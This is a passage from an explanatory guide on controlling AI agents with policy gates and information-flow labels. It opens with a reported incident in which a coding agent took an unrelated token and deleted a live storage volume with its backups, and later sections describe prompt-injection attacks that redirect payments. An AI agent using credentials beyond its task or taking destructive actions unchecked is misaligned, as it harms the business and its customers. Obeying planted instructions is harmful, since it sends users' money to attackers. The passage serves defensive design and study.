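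The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it could also delete storage. The agent used the token in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, and the volume was deleted in nine seconds.

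The volume held live data. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that it had the same name in staging and in production. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The model wrote this after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. Still, the events look like overreach, since the agent was trying to finish its task and there was no sign of an attacker.

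The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway eventually recovered the data, and Crane announced this on April 27 (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

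The two accounts differ on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they couldn't. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Even a project token might have been too broad, because Crane needed one that could only change domains.

Checks were missing or inadequate at almost every point:

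- Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both warned the agent against destructive actions. Neither could stop a request.
- The harness let the deletion run as a shell command. Crane notes that Cursor advertises guardrails for such commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.
- No sandbox kept the agent away from an unrelated file containing a token, or stopped a testing job from reaching the API that controlled live systems.
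- The token was long-lived, sat on disk and carried authority over the whole account.
- Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately and asked for no confirmation. The same deletion through Railway's dashboard, the website that people use, had a 48-hour delay and an undo button.
- Nothing confirmed which system the volume belonged to. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, ZTAC, that identifies the object a request will affect before deciding whether to allow it.
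- The deletion also removed the customer's access to the backups, so they offered no quick way back.

A gateway in front of Railway's MCP server would not have helped, because the agent sent its request straight to the API. Abdelwahab recommends that server as a safer route for agents, since it offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on disk. It is safer, but it can't protect a customer whose files contain a powerful token. Railway's more useful change was to delay every deletion by 48 hours. The service itself enforces the delay, so it applies whichever route the request takes, including the API.

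### Listing every route to an effect

Railway had put a good check on one route to deletion and none on another. An audit that starts from the agent's tool list could easily miss this, because the second route wasn't on the list. It is better to start from the effect:

1. Choose an effect that the policy holds or refuses, and describe it without naming a tool. "Money leaves the company's account" is better than "the payment tool runs".
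2. List every route to it. Include shell and code tools, web browsers, other tool servers, other agents that this one can instruct, scheduled jobs, and people who might act on its emails.
3. Search everything the agent can read for keys and passwords, and add a route for each one that could produce the effect.
4. For each route, write down which checkpoint covers it, what that checkpoint inspects and who could switch it off.
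5. Compare the rules. If two routes lead to the same effect, the easier one sets the real level of protection.
6. Close the routes that nobody needs. If several must stay open, put the check in the service where they meet.
7. Set the gate to refuse everything and try each route with a test account. If the effect still happens, that route bypasses the gate.

The office assistant's obvious way to make a payment is the payment tool, which the gateway covers. But the search in step 3 might find an old spreadsheet on the company's drive with a login for the bank's website. The assistant has no browser today, but someone may add one later, so the company should change the password and delete the file.

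The assistant could also bypass any gate on the payment tool by emailing the bookkeeper to ask her to pay an invoice. She might do it, believing that the request came from her manager. The company could tell her to confirm new account numbers by phone, no matter who asks for the payment, or have the bank's system require the finance manager's approval for any new payee.

The supplier list needs the same treatment, because anyone who can edit it can turn a new account into an approved one. The assistant can't edit the list for now, because it can only read files on the drive. A file-editing tool would let it do so even if the payment policy stayed the same, so the company should repeat the audit whenever someone gives the assistant a new tool, server or key.

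Approved payments that haven't gone out yet also belong on the list. Zhou and Zhang warn that a delayed action can run after its permission is no longer valid, so the gate should check the five o'clock batch again before releasing the money.

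## Writing rules that software can enforce

A company that routes every payment through a checkpoint still has to define which payments the checkpoint should allow. A bookkeeper can follow an instruction like "Take care with new suppliers", but a program needs rules it can test against the exact call it has received.

### Trigger, condition and decision

A rule has a trigger (the kind of call it applies to), a condition (a test with a yes-or-no answer) and a decision (allow the call, ask a person or deny it). In the company's rule about new accounts, the trigger is a call to the payment tool, the condition is that the account isn't on the supplier list, and the decision is to ask the finance manager.

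*AgentSpec* (2025), an early policy language for agents, builds rules in almost this form, from a trigger, conditions and a list of responses. A response can stop the agent, run an action chosen in advance, or tell the model that it was about to break a rule and have it plan again. *Progent* (2025) concentrates on permissions, with rules that allow or forbid particular tools and arguments. A language model can draft the narrowest set of permissions for each user request and revise it as the work goes on. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that this revision could be vulnerable because it relies on prompting, and recommends having a separate model evaluate each change in isolation from the agent.

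Commercial versions now exist. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and checks each request against rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. It left its preview stage in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A payment rule for the office assistant might look roughly like this:

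```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank__transfer_money",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 2000 &&
  ["EXAMPLE-1107", "EXAMPLE-3350"].contains(context.input.account)
};
```

This permits payments under £2,000 to two listed accounts. As AWS explains, the gateway blocks everything else by default. A call passes only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, so adding a "forbid" rule can never let more through. The gateway can only allow or deny a call, so a developer who wants "ask" has to build it from those two, for example by denying the payment until the gate has an approval for that exact call.

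The Cedar rule above checks one request at a time, so it can't limit the daily total. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* introduces a second open-source language, Dogwood, for rules that span several calls, such as rate limits, required sequences and running totals.

### Three rules for the office assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyzes an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. They suit the office assistant well:

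| Rule | Trigger | Condition | Decision | What the gate must remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | Sending an email | The body contains personal data, and the recipient is not on the approved list | Deny | Nothing |
| Daily cap per payee | Making a payment | Today's total for this payee plus this payment is over the limit | Deny | One total for each payee and day |
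| Nothing sent after revocation | Sending anything | The user has revoked the assistant's access | Deny | Whether the user has revoked access |

Suppose the cap is £1,000. This company pays larger bills and would need a higher cap, but £1,000 keeps the sums simple. The assistant pays a supplier £400, and the gate records a total of £400. A second payment of £400 brings the total to £800. A third payment of £300 would bring it to £1,100, so the gate refuses it. The total stays at £800 because no money moved, and the assistant could still pay that supplier £200 the same day.

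The arithmetic is simple, but the gate needs reliable inputs. Ray has a trusted clock date each payment, since an assistant that supplied its own dates could reset the daily total by entering a new one. Amounts can't be negative, or a payment of minus £500 would lower the total and allow more spending. The company should also keep totals by account number, because "Northfield Paper" and "Northfield Paper Ltd" might otherwise have separate caps.

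The revocation rule needs only one yes-or-no record, which the gate checks again before releasing anything delayed. The rule about personal data is by far the hardest of the three, though it looks just as easy in the table, because no exact test can determine whether a piece of text contains personal data.

### What a gate can and can't enforce

A gate can't enforce some rules, however carefully they are written. Ray proves which rules can be enforced by a gate that decides before each action and can't undo the action afterwards.

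In the proof, a gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything when all the agent's proposals comply with the rule. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that refuses everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

Ray's theorem is that a gate can have both properties only if every violation of the rule occurs at a definite step and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair it. The gate must also be able to recognize that step from what it remembers and the tests it can run. If both conditions hold, it is straightforward to build a gate that keeps track of what has happened and refuses any action that would be the violating step. The daily cap qualifies because the £300 payment is the step that would break the rule.

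Other rules fail because an agent can violate them without the violation showing at any definite step. At every point, the agent's actions so far could still turn out to comply. A transparent gate has to allow each action, because an agent that was going to comply might have taken it too. It ends up allowing the entire violation, so it is not sound.

Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. Suppose the assistant proposes to pay £400. If the gate refuses, it may be blocking an assistant that would have confirmed the payment. If the gate allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the assistant has broken the rule and the money has gone. The violation can't be dated to any particular day, because the confirmation could always arrive the next day.

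In older theories of monitoring, the monitor could get around this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrived. The company can do the same if the payment can wait, but its rule then becomes "confirm, then pay", which a gate can enforce. A 24-hour deadline makes it clear when the rule has been broken, but it doesn't help much because a gate can only block actions such as payments and can't stop the deadline from passing. A better substitute is to block new payments to a supplier while an earlier one is unconfirmed.

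Duties like this may be better left to the harness. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a language model compiles an in-car assistant's written policy into several types of rule, including rules for actions that the system must take. One rule reads the position of every window and, for each value above 20, fills in the required call for that window. The office assistant's harness could similarly send a confirmation after each payment, without relying on the model to do so.

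### Checking a set of rules automatically

A company that adds rules for a year will probably end up with some that conflict or never apply. AWS offers a service that checks for such problems automatically. Developers can describe a rule in plain English, and the service drafts it in Cedar, compares it with the tools' definitions and flags rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

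Such checking has a mathematical limit. Ray considers a basic question about a set of rules, which is whether it could ever block anything. No program can answer that question for every set of rules if the policy language has two running totals that can go up and down, and rules can test whether a total is zero. A language with these features can imitate any computer program, and no program can always determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

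The question can be answered in a narrower language, where totals can only rise, each rule can compare a total only with a fixed number, and rules can't depend on one another. The daily cap and the revocation rule both fit these limits. If the company let refunds reduce a payee's total, the cap would no longer fit. The gate could still enforce it, but Ray's guarantee that a checker can analyze it would no longer apply.

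Checkers of this kind cannot detect when a rule differs from what the company intended. If someone types a cap of £10,000 instead of £1,000, the rule is still consistent, so the checker reports no error.

### Hand-written gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where a gate made an agent better at its job. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including those the policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a booking that wasn't eligible for cancellation, see no error and report success. Silent mistakes of this kind made up 78% of the observed failures of an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

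Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates in ordinary code to refuse ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and edits to records that the agent hasn't read. Each refusal includes a reason, so the agent can try something else. Over 250 attempts, the gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 new attempts gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

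Success went up because a forbidden change leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, which already counts as a failed task, and blocking the change gives the agent another chance. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the shop's own tools reject many forbidden requests, and adding a set of gates made no clear difference.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls in the researchers' audit, all of them correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly. Code gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong, so Reddy and colleagues recommend auditing each gate separately. Their gates also let a call through if the gate's own code crashes. That may be tolerable in a benchmark, but a payment gate should block the call.

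In one task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation. The agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and those without did so at most once in 16. The gate checks eligibility in the database, so the customer's claims don't affect the result.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes for a gate to catch, but they still make some. The same four gates raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that the researchers didn't repeat. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a different gate on the airline tasks and reports that the gate sent back only about one proposal in every twelve runs by Claude Opus 4.6.

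### Compiling a written policy into rules

Many companies already have their rules in a document. Turning that document into code by hand takes someone who understands both the policy and the tools, and the work starts again when the policy changes. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, have a language model do the translation in advance and then enforce the result with ordinary code. Their compiler works like this:

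1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the condition should govern. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the tools' definitions, and repairs or rejects rules that couldn't work.
4. The compiler keeps the rules that most of the five attempts agree on, and stores each one with the policy sentence it came from.

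People write the list of conditions and the code that tests them beforehand. The list has 34 conditions for three kinds of business. The airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool when the booking is in basic economy.

Some rules are prohibitions, which block a call while a condition holds, and others are preconditions, which block a call until a condition holds. When information about the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition stops it, so the compiler defaults to preconditions for anything that needs confirmation or authorization. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get a payment approved by claiming that the user agreed to it. Each confirmation covers one attempt at a change, so the agent has to ask again if the attempt fails.

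The third step was essential. The model turned a clause telling the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the only two that could authenticate anybody, so the agent could never have used any of them. Another rule would have required a customer's approval to look up a flight's status. Of the 79 rules that the model proposed for the airline, 37% had structural defects like these, as did 13% of the 53 it proposed for the shop. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function.

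They tested the surviving rules on τ²-bench, with an agent running on a small open model, Gemma 4 26B. They counted violations with a separate set of rules written by hand, to avoid grading the gate against its own rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, with gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed, single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

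Neither difference in single-attempt success is statistically significant, but the airline agent became clearly more consistent. Its estimated chance of completing a task three times in a row rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. It also made only a third as many changes as before without a fall in task success, so the gate doesn't appear to have reduced violations simply by preventing work. The size of the reduction depends partly on how strictly one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

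Yu and colleagues also built a version of a rival design, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change and decides whether the policy allows it. The gate and this checker did about equally well on the 50 airline tasks. The gate completed 47.6% of single attempts and the checker 47.2%. The checker completed more tasks on all five attempts, 38.0% to 32.0%, but with so few tasks the difference could be chance. The checker made 347 model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, whereas the gate made no model calls and decided in microseconds. With a model that the researchers could run on their own machines, the checker completed only 16.0% of tasks on all five attempts, well behind the gate. For this policy, then, the gate's rules provided most of the benefit of having a model read the conversation, without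 the extra calls and delay.

Compiled rules can also stop prompt injection. In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads, attackers reached their goal in 46.5% of attempts without the gate and in none of 288 attempts with it. The rule most responsible for this allows money to go only to people the user has named or the account has dealt with before. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, which makes this result less independent than the airline result.

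When Progent was run on the same tasks, 5.6% of the attacks succeeded. Progent's model drafts permissions from the user's request, and a request such as "pay the bill, like last month" doesn't name an account, so the permissions didn't block payments to the attacker's account. The company's policy covered such payments however the user phrased the request. But in 8 of the 288 attempts, the injected instructions led the agent to send an unrequested payment to someone the account had paid before, which the policy allowed.

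### Wrong translations and missing cases

A rule can pass every structural check and still mean something different from the policy. In a test with a telephone company's policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send them.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had gone well, which strongly suggests the rule is wrong. AWS offers a similar check for live traffic, a log-only mode in which the gateway records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. A company could run new rules this way for a week and then review the requests they would have refused.

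Replay catches a rule that is wrong nearly every time but can easily miss one that is wrong only occasionally. The rule about basic economy tickets also refused some customers who only wanted a better cabin on the same flights, which the airline's policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it.

Missing rules are even harder to notice, because they trigger nothing. The compiler drew rules from only 8 of the 12 sections in the shop's policy. Of the 40 violations that got past the retail gate, 21 fell under two clauses that no compiled rule covered, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for the same item. AgentSpec's developers measured both kinds of error in rules that a language model had written for robots and similar agents. Yu and colleagues report precision of about 96% and recall of about 71%, so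 the rules missed dangers much more often than they flagged harmless actions.

Writing next to each clause of the policy the rule that enforces it, or the reason there is none, makes omissions visible. Starting from no access, as Saltzer and Schroeder advise, also makes them visible, but it can block legitimate work. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. A solver then searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated security requirement, and the rules go into use only if it finds none. On tasks from AgentDyn, another benchmark with planted attacks, an agent completed 76.7% with no defense, 60.0% under rules developed for AgentDyn, and 10.0% under rules developed for AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo rules, and the security proof was sound, but the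 rules blocked most of the work because they had been drafted for a different benchmark's tasks.

### When no exact test exists

Before the assistant emails an outside accountant, the gate has to determine whether the message contains personal data. Code can find a bank account number by its format, but it can't reliably recognize "the colleague who has been off since her operation" as health information about an identifiable person.

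Ray's theorem assumes that the gate evaluates every condition correctly. The rule about personal data depends on a model or some other fallible detector, so the gate will sometimes miss personal data and sometimes block a harmless email. On paper, this rule still looks as definite as the daily cap, so it helps to mark in the policy which conditions are exact and which are estimates.

AWS lets customers use such a detector in a rule. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the gateway can consider the results of a scan for sensitive information when it applies its rules. The decision follows mechanically from the scan, so an error in the scan can lead to a wrong decision.

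JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act*, uses a language model to turn the policy into code and yes-or-no questions. The code checks whatever can be determined from the tools' records, such as dates and amounts. The questions cover whatever depends on the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the change. A second model answers the questions with probabilities, and an answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. With JevAct, four of six agents completed more airline tasks in all three attempts, and two completed fewer.

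After JevAct sends a proposal back twice, it lets the next one through unchecked so that the agent can't get stuck. This means it isn't a sound gate in Ray's terms, even where the conditions are exact. A payment gate shouldn't work this way. Such a gate could instead refuse again and pass the matter to a person.

The company can often replace a rule that is hard to check with a stricter one that is easier to check. For example, it could hold every email to an address outside the approved list, whatever the email contains. The gate can check the address exactly, so no personal data reaches an unlisted address without approval, but someone will have to approve many harmless emails. The company could also refuse any outside email written after the assistant has opened the payroll file, which relies on tracking where information came from.

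### Rules and the user's intent

There are strong reasons to use exact rules where they fit. They give consistent answers, nobody can get past the gate by arguing for an exception, and an auditor can read them before the agent runs. AWS points out that this approach only scales if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behavior, which is certainly true of ten short rules.

The objection is that rules check an agent's actions but not its intentions. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) ran AgentSpec on recorded sessions, using three default rules that cover deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. The agents in those sessions failed in other ways, such as drifting from their role or rewriting their own goals. Someone could add more rules, but they would have very little to match when an agent does the wrong job through ordinary, permitted calls.

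The same limitation makes rules block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues tried their gate on AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, where a user might ask the agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The compiled rules allowed the agent to open links and message people only if the user had named them, so they blocked links posted by colleagues along with links planted by attackers. The attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. In banking, where users mostly pay people they name or have paid before, success on ordinary tasks fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

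Suppose the user tells the office assistant on Monday, "Don't pay Northfield until the missing boxes arrive," and on Friday asks it to pay the week's invoices. The rules all allow the payment, because Northfield is on the supplier list, its account number hasn't changed, and the bill is below every limit. The company could have the harness turn Monday's message into a temporary rule, but something has to understand the message first. Exact rules are best kept for limits that should hold whatever the user wants, such as the cap and the supplier list. A person, or a model that can read the conversation, should judge whether the user wants this particular payment made today.

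## Tracking where information came from before allowing an action

When the finance manager reviewed the payment to Northfield Paper, she could see that the new account number came from an email received that morning. Software had to keep a record of the number's source from the mailbox to the payment request, even though a language model had read the email and written the request.

The standard method for tracking where information came from is information-flow control. Software labels each piece of data as it enters the system, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before a consequential action. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the method in 1976, and several research groups have recently adapted it to AI agents.

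### Labels and how they combine

A label usually has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data.

When a program mixes data, the result takes the stricter value of each part. Trusted data mixed with untrusted data gives untrusted data. For confidentiality, the result's readers are the people who appear on every list. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A summary of both could reveal the contents of either, so only B and C may read it:

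{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

At the office assistant's company, only the owner and the finance manager may read the payroll file. The owner, the finance manager and the outside auditor may read the invoices. If the assistant writes a report from both, the auditor may not read it, even if it contains no salary information.

Nobody can easily tell which parts of a language model's input shaped a particular sentence in its output. The default is therefore to give the output the combined label of everything in the input, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes. This is safe but often too strict.

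Mixing data never makes a label looser. Loosening one takes a separate decision. Endorsement turns untrusted data into trusted data, and declassification adds readers.

### The two standard rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out two rules that later systems have reused:

- An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted sources alone influenced it.
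- Data may leave only if every recipient may read it.

The rule about recipients limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who has taken over the assistant might get it to send the payroll report to the owner at an inconvenient time, but not to a stranger.

For tools that send data out, a company can require a call to pass both rules or just one of them. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the payroll file to a new accountant who isn't on the file's list of readers. If passing one rule is enough, the gate allows the email, because only the user's own request led to it and the user presumably meant it. If the company requires both, the gate stops the email until someone adds the accountant to the list.

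Applied literally, the rule about trusted sources would stop almost every invoice payment, because the amount comes from an outside email. Costa and colleagues avoid this by labeling each argument of a call separately. For example, a message's recipient might have to come from a trusted source, while its text could include web search results. The company could require that the decision to pay come from the user and the account number from its supplier list, but accept the amount from the invoice if it is within the £2,000 limit. The new Northfield account number would fail this test because it came from an email.

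### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

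Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works and give a sample plan. A similar plan for the office assistant might look like this:

```
invoice = read_mail("latest from Northfield Paper")
details = ask_reader("Extract the amount and account", invoice)
transfer_money(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

CaMeL would handle it in four steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It doesn't see any mail.
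2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the invoice and records where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the two values. This model has no tools. The interpreter gives both values the invoice's label, since text in the invoice could have misled the model.
4. Before the transfer, the interpreter runs a policy written for that tool. The policy examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm.

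A hidden instruction in the invoice can't add a line to the plan, because the planning model finished the plan before the invoice was opened. But the instruction can change the account number that the second model extracts. Separating the models would not by itself stop the money from going to the attacker, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

Plans can contain conditions, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it today". An attacker who controls the invoice controls whether the payment happens, even if every argument of the payment is trusted. *SPA* (2026), a later system that also plans first, gives every step inside a condition or loop the label of the data that the condition or loop depends on.

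A complete plan also lets a system check rules that a gate can't enforce one call at a time, such as Ray's example that every payment is eventually confirmed. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's plan into a model of all the routes it could take and check these rules before any tool runs. If a route breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that route and tries to repair the plan. The check can verify that the plan includes sending a confirmation email, but the email might still bounce. The check also simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe plans.

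### FIDES: labeling the running context

An agent often can't plan every step in advance. If the user asks it to deal with their inbox, the steps depend on what the emails contain. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes and keeps a running label for everything in the model's context window.

The context starts out trusted. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For an email, the model might see the date but only a placeholder for the text. The model can pass the variable to another tool unopened or have a separate model without tools extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the gate may refuse later actions.

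FIDES can also restrict the form of an answer. To find out whether any of three emails asks for a meeting, the planning model can request a yes or no and read only that answer, not the emails. The label records that the answer has two possible values, and a policy can accept it because a "yes" can't contain an attacker's instructions. An attacker could still cause a false "yes", so this method suits calendar entries better than payments.

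### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. Of the planted attacks, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded with label checks switched on. The researchers had given an untrusted label to every field that any attack in the benchmark used, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. A company labeling its own data doesn't have such a list of attacks.

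The checks also stopped legitimate work. The agents completed these shares of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the lost work, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. Using o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, but its citation for that figure leads to a different paper.

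Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons are unfair to labels, because in practice an agent without labels would ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted how many tasks each design could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, 59.1%. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use web browsers, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But WASP's tasks only involve commenting on a post or upvoting it, so the agent never had to open any untrusted text.

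### Label creep

Suppose the assistant opens a supplier's web page, and two hours later the user asks it to change a meeting. If the page is still in the context window, the new request gets an untrusted label by default, and the gate holds it. Everything the assistant does from then on also counts as untrusted. Researchers call this label creep. It is the main reason success on Slack tasks in the table above fell from 93.3% to 20.0% when the agent hid nothing.

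Long sessions make label creep worse because more data enters the context. Compaction doesn't solve this, since a summary inherits the labels of whatever the model summarized. The list of permitted readers also shrinks, and after a morning's work it may contain only the user.

If the gate asks for approval instead of refusing, the user gets many requests. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each needing a consequential action. Once the agent has read the email, it needs ten approvals. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email before opening it, and then carry out all ten tasks. It also tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so the model can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. With o4-mini, these changes cut approvals on completed AgentDojo tasks from 36.8 under FIDES to 19.2, while the completion rate fell from 75.7% to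 73.2%.

The researchers took those counts from recorded runs and assumed that a person would have approved each request. Endorsement also relies heavily on one decision, since a user who misses a hidden instruction in the email has approved whatever follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar shortcut for declassification, because whether something should be shared depends on who will receive it and why.

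Another remedy is to divide the work among several agents, so that untrusted or confidential data reaches only some of them. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model, using thousands of random tasks and several ways of connecting the agents. They compared each arrangement with an ideal one in which agents exchange data directly and only when the task requires it. In a twenty-call task with five agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through one coordinator raised the share of calls affected by sensitive data by about 5 percentage points over the ideal. The gap grew with longer tasks.

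Using more agents reduced label creep but increased the number of connections to monitor, which in some arrangements grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also reduced creep. The office assistant's company could have one agent for payroll and another for supplier mail. Even the ideal arrangement left some creep, because some tasks combine sensitive data with everything else.

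### Sightline: dropping labels that don't belong

Much of the creep comes from assuming that every input influenced the output. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to identify which inputs did. Their system examines attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier parts of a text when processing later ones.

Sightline builds on a proof that in a transformer, the design behind most language models, a small change to an input can affect the output only through the attention the model gives to that input. But the amount of attention is not a reliable measure of influence, because a model can attend heavily to an input without using it, and an input that gets little attention can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labeled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and sets its threshold so that it misses only a chosen share of real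 influences.

The researchers replayed tool calls by an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while it was under attack in AgentDojo. Sightline removed 50.0% of the labels that came from inputs with no influence, compared with 38.3% for the best rival method. It missed 3.9% of real influences, against a target of 5%. Under a rule that blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels, none of the 34 attack calls got through.

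With only 34 calls, the true rate of attacks getting through could be as high as about 8%. Sightline's limit on misses is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Attackers can deliberately write text that doesn't resemble them. For payments above a few hundred pounds, the company would do better to keep the stricter labels and accept some extra approvals.

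Sightline adds only about 2% to the time that Qwen3-8B takes to generate a reply. It needs access to a model's internal workings, which commercial providers rarely offer, but in the researchers' tests an open model could stand in for a closed one with little loss of accuracy.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source. A company using these estimates in a gate would still have to set a cutoff for how much influence from a stranger's email is too much.

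### FLOWSH: labels for shell commands

FIDES relies on tools with predictable effects, which a shell tool doesn't have. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, therefore watch what each command does while it runs. Their system works like this:

1. The agent requests a command. FLOWSH gives the command a starting label, taken from the agent's context, and runs it in a sandbox.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and a network proxy records every server it contacts. FLOWSH adds their labels to the command's label as it runs.
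3. Any file changes go into a holding layer, where other programs can't use them. When the command finishes, FLOWSH compares its final label with the rules for each changed file. It applies the changes if the rules allow all of them, and otherwise asks the user.
4. The proxy checks each network request before sending it. If the rules don't allow the request, the proxy withholds it and the command carries on without it. The agent can then ask the user to approve that destination for a later command.
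5. FLOWSH labels the command's output and any files it changed, and stores the file labels with the files. If the agent reads one of those files in a new session next week, the label still applies.

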